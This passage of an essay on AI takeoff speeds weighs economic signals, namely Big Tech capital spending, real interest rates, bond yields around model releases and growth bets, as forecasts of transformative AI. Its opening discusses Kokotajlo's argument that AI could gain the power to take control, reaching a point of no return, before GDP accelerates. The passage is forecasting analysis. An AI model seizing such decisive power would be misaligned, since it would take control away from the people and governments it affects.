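Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonisation. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already clear that other societies could do little to reverse this. Growth in world output did not accelerate strongly until around 1850. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, far less time than most technologies need to spread through an economy. Kokotajlo warns against relying on such analogies, and this one shows only that power can shift before growth does. Colonisation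 also took centuries, which left time for other kinds of evidence to build up.

The cost argument is easier to check. If the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a system that costs $1 million a day will cost about $77,000 a day after one year, $5,900 after two and $455 after three, which is comparable to a skilled worker's pay. A great deal could happen in those three years before the system affects GDP, but the head start is limited, and rivals would be getting similar systems in the meantime.

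Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is the best-known advocate of the opposite view. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expects the economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He argues that somewhat weaker AI systems will come before the most powerful ones and will already have transformed the world, because developers and their customers have a strong incentive to use them profitably. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gives a faster takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

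Even if Christiano is right, the warning could be short. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this for AI that is a perfect substitute for people and whose output triples every year. The warning is also short in the table's example, which meets Christiano's condition. The first four-year doubling ends only about a year before the first one-year doubling ends.

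The disagreement is about whether AI gains the abilities that give it decisive power before or after those that make it widely useful, and how long each takes to have an effect. One objection to Kokotajlo is that there are many more ways to be useful than to take control, so some economic effect should come first. He replies that speeding up the economy might require automating about 30 percent of human tasks, and that those tasks could easily include enough to make a takeover possible. Both that claim and the opposite assumption are guesses. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can make historic advances in a field without any visible effect on GDP, although the ability to prove theorems doesn't give anyone control over a government.

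Kokotajlo is not confident about the order of events and accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. He claims that output is a poor proxy for that point. In response to the objection that major commercial uses should at least come before that point, he agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better measure than world output, since investors can respond to a new ability long before anyone has built the factories to use it.

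## Investment and asset prices as forecasts

Companies order chips and build data centres long before customers pay for the services they will provide. The price of a 30-year bond depends on the incomes people expect to have in the 2050s. If firms and investors foresaw faster economic growth, investment and bond prices could change years before GDP did.

### What would justify the spending

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the capital spending of five US companies to work out what their managers must expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies and analysts forecast a total of $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. These totals are larger than AI investment in the US national accounts because they include spending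 abroad and non-AI spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

Economists call this method revealed preference because they infer beliefs from what people do. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year and that investors require a 15 percent return. Equipment that costs $100 must then bring in $40 in its first year, after wages and other running costs. At that rate, $755 billion of equipment must bring in about $300 billion, or six times OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2026.

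In the model, the capital that companies want is proportional to the AI sector's productivity. Spending of $155 billion a year was enough to maintain about $620 billion of capital. If productivity rises 2.7-fold, the companies want about $1,670 billion. Reaching that level and replacing worn-out equipment would cost about $2,450 billion from 2024 to 2027, which matches the companies' actual and projected spending. If productivity rose by less, they would be investing at a loss. Total factor productivity (TFP), which excludes the contribution of the extra capital, rises about 1.9-fold.

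About three quarters of the $2,450 billion comes from the figures for 2026 and 2027, which were still forecasts. If spending stayed flat in 2027, the same formula would give a 2.4-fold rise in productivity. The estimate could also be too low. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter calculate a 3.4- to 5-fold rise if the companies mostly catch up near the end of the period.

To look further ahead, they assume a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold rise in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

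| Further rises in productivity | Assumed probability | AI sector's share of output | Total GDP gain from AI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Only the first row follows from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the probabilities don't show what managers believe. Even in the last row, growth averages only about 7 percent a year over seven years, which is well short of explosive. All three rows depend on the assumption that AI output keeps its price as it becomes plentiful, which leaves out bottlenecks that could limit its value.

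The first productivity rise could also come from more customers for today's models, which would make extra data centres just as profitable as better AI would. The companies' spending is therefore evidence that they expect good returns from running models, but much weaker evidence that they expect AI to accelerate its own development.

### If the companies are wrong or racing one another

Managers may be too optimistic, as telecommunications companies were when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. If customers wanted less AI than managers expected, shares in the companies investing in AI would fall, some of those companies might fail to repay their debts, and the drop in investment would reduce GDP.

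A technology can be useful even if companies overbuild it. Wachter and Wachter point out that US railway track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and has since shrunk to roughly 93,000. Income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. But railway companies could use their track for decades, whereas AI chips last about four years. A company that built data centres ten years too early would have little useful equipment left when demand arrived.

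A race could produce too much investment even if everyone were right about the technology. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and each thinks it has a 40 percent chance of winning all of it. Each could justify spending up to $400 billion, so together they might spend $2 trillion.

Wachter and Wachter test for this by repeating their calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranges from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so they conclude that each company still expects a large gain. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company could double its capacity in the expectation of taking its rivals' customers, even if the sector's productivity never changes. The estimate could instead be too low, because cautious managers or a company protecting a monopoly might invest too little.

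### Why an expected explosion should raise interest rates

Interest rates depend on the expectations of many more people. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

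People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. People who expect AI to kill them have less reason to save too. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract the remaining savings. The simplest version of the theory is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. The remaining term, ρ, is the rate at which people discount the future, including for the risk of death. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent.

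At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

Low interest rates are good evidence against a near-certain explosion, but much weaker evidence against a possible one. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that by the time a 30-year bond pays out, people will be dead or so rich that the money is worthless to them. The bond is then worth 20 percent less, which adds only about 0.7 percentage points to its yearly yield. The same chance within ten years would add about 2.2 points to the yield of a ten-year bond. Interest rates are therefore most informative about the shortest timelines.

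To test the theory, Chow and colleagues compared ten-year growth forecasts with ten-year real interest rates in many countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point over five years, real rates rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points on average. But changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the variation in rates, and none of the forecasts was close to 30 percent growth. On the risk of death, Chow and colleagues cite studies of individuals, such as one finding that people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

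### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Uncertainty can lower interest rates, because people save more when they fear becoming poorer. It can also make rates respond less to good news, since people who dislike risk give less weight to the chance of a boom. Wachter and Wachter consider an economy with only an AI sector and a 4 percent chance of a new boom each year. The possibility of booms raises the real rate by about 2 percentage points if people are mildly averse to risk, but by only about 0.5 points at the higher risk aversion used in their main results. Companies could therefore expect a large boom while interest rates barely moved.

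Unequal gains could also keep rates low, since people who expect to lose their jobs would save more. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have more influence on prices and that 30 percent growth would have to benefit the whole economy. This reply is less convincing for the years before such growth begins, when many people might see only the threat to their wages.

Another objection, from work by Trammell, is that new products could keep extra money valuable no matter how rich people become. Someone who expects AI to produce treatments that add decades of healthy life might save more now to afford them.

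Finally, investors may be inattentive. Chow and colleagues argued that if markets were wrong, anyone could profit by betting that rates would rise, and they put the potential gains in US government bonds alone at $1 trillion. But the bet pays only once other investors change their minds. The profit would be useless if AI killed everyone before then, and would matter little if AI had already made everyone rich. Investors might also have to wait many years, so rates could stay wrong for a long time.

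Wachter and Wachter put the 30-year real rate at 2.7 percent in May 2026, 1.1 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. Government borrowing and other factors unrelated to AI also affect rates. If AI caused the whole rise, investors might see about a 28 percent chance of extinction or near-unlimited wealth within 30 years, or they might equally expect growth to be about one percentage point faster, with no explosion. Professional forecasters have moved toward the second view. Their median forecast of productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3 percent in 2023 to 1.8 percent in early 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026).

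### Bond yields around model releases

One way to isolate AI's effect on bond yields is to look at how they change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released major models. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if the models had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

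Andrews and Farboodi compared these falls with changes around random dates in the same years. The fall was larger than chance would easily explain within 15 trading days of a release (p = 0.04 after correcting for the number of bonds tested), but not within 30 (p = 0.13). They then used the forecasting site Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where forecasters brought forward their expected date for general AI, but showed no clear change around the other 13.

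In the simple theory, falling yields mean investors expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over 30 releases. A drop that large is hard to believe when professional forecasters were raising their productivity forecasts.

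Other explanations are compatible with faster growth. AI may enrich shareholders while reducing the expected incomes of people who buy government bonds, leading those people to save more. Or the gains may go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive and put some of it into bonds. Faster growth could also make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, which would make its bonds safer. The price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against this last explanation.

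Even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields rise after releases of open models, which anyone can download. This rise may partly offset the effect of closed releases. In 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* concluded from earlier results that they do not. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude from a similar fall in yields that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Both readings are possible because the study does not establish why yields moved.

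### Falling shares and a bet on growth

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, but a small change in expectations can cause a large fall in share prices. Wachter and Wachter note that dividends from large US companies were about 1.1 percent of share prices in May 2026. If investors require a real return of 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 6.9 percent a year. Prices would fall by a quarter if investors lowered that expectation to 6.6 percent, or if they raised the required return by 0.35 percentage points and expected the same growth.

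Chow and colleagues give further reasons to distrust share prices as forecasts of transformative AI. Shares would be worthless if AI caused human extinction, and governments might take over a company that developed extremely powerful AI. Faster growth would raise future profits, but also the interest rate at which investors discount them. Share prices could therefore fall even as investors became more confident that transformative AI was coming.

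Moll and Imas's bet that annual growth in US real GDP per person will stay below 15 percent through 2033 is easier to interpret, because it specifies an outcome and a date. But they could win even if their own baseline of 4 to 5 percent were far too low and a forecast they cite, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent, were nearly right. Someone betting on explosive growth would also collect the winnings when money mattered least, which is the same problem that someone betting on interest rates has.

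Investors in AI are betting on how it will affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) finds that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

### Beliefs about returns and measured returns

Investors base their expectations largely on public benchmarks, revenue figures and forecasts. If a strong benchmark result raises share prices, the rise is therefore not independent evidence that AI improved. Managers' investment decisions can provide more evidence, because managers also know about unpublished orders and how heavily customers use their data centres. But this information mostly concerns demand for existing services.

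A direct measurement is stronger evidence than a share price because others can check the method. If a developer measured the returns to its own software research, the result would bear directly on whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. A rise in the developer's share price could have many other causes, and even if investors were reacting to those returns, they could have misjudged them.
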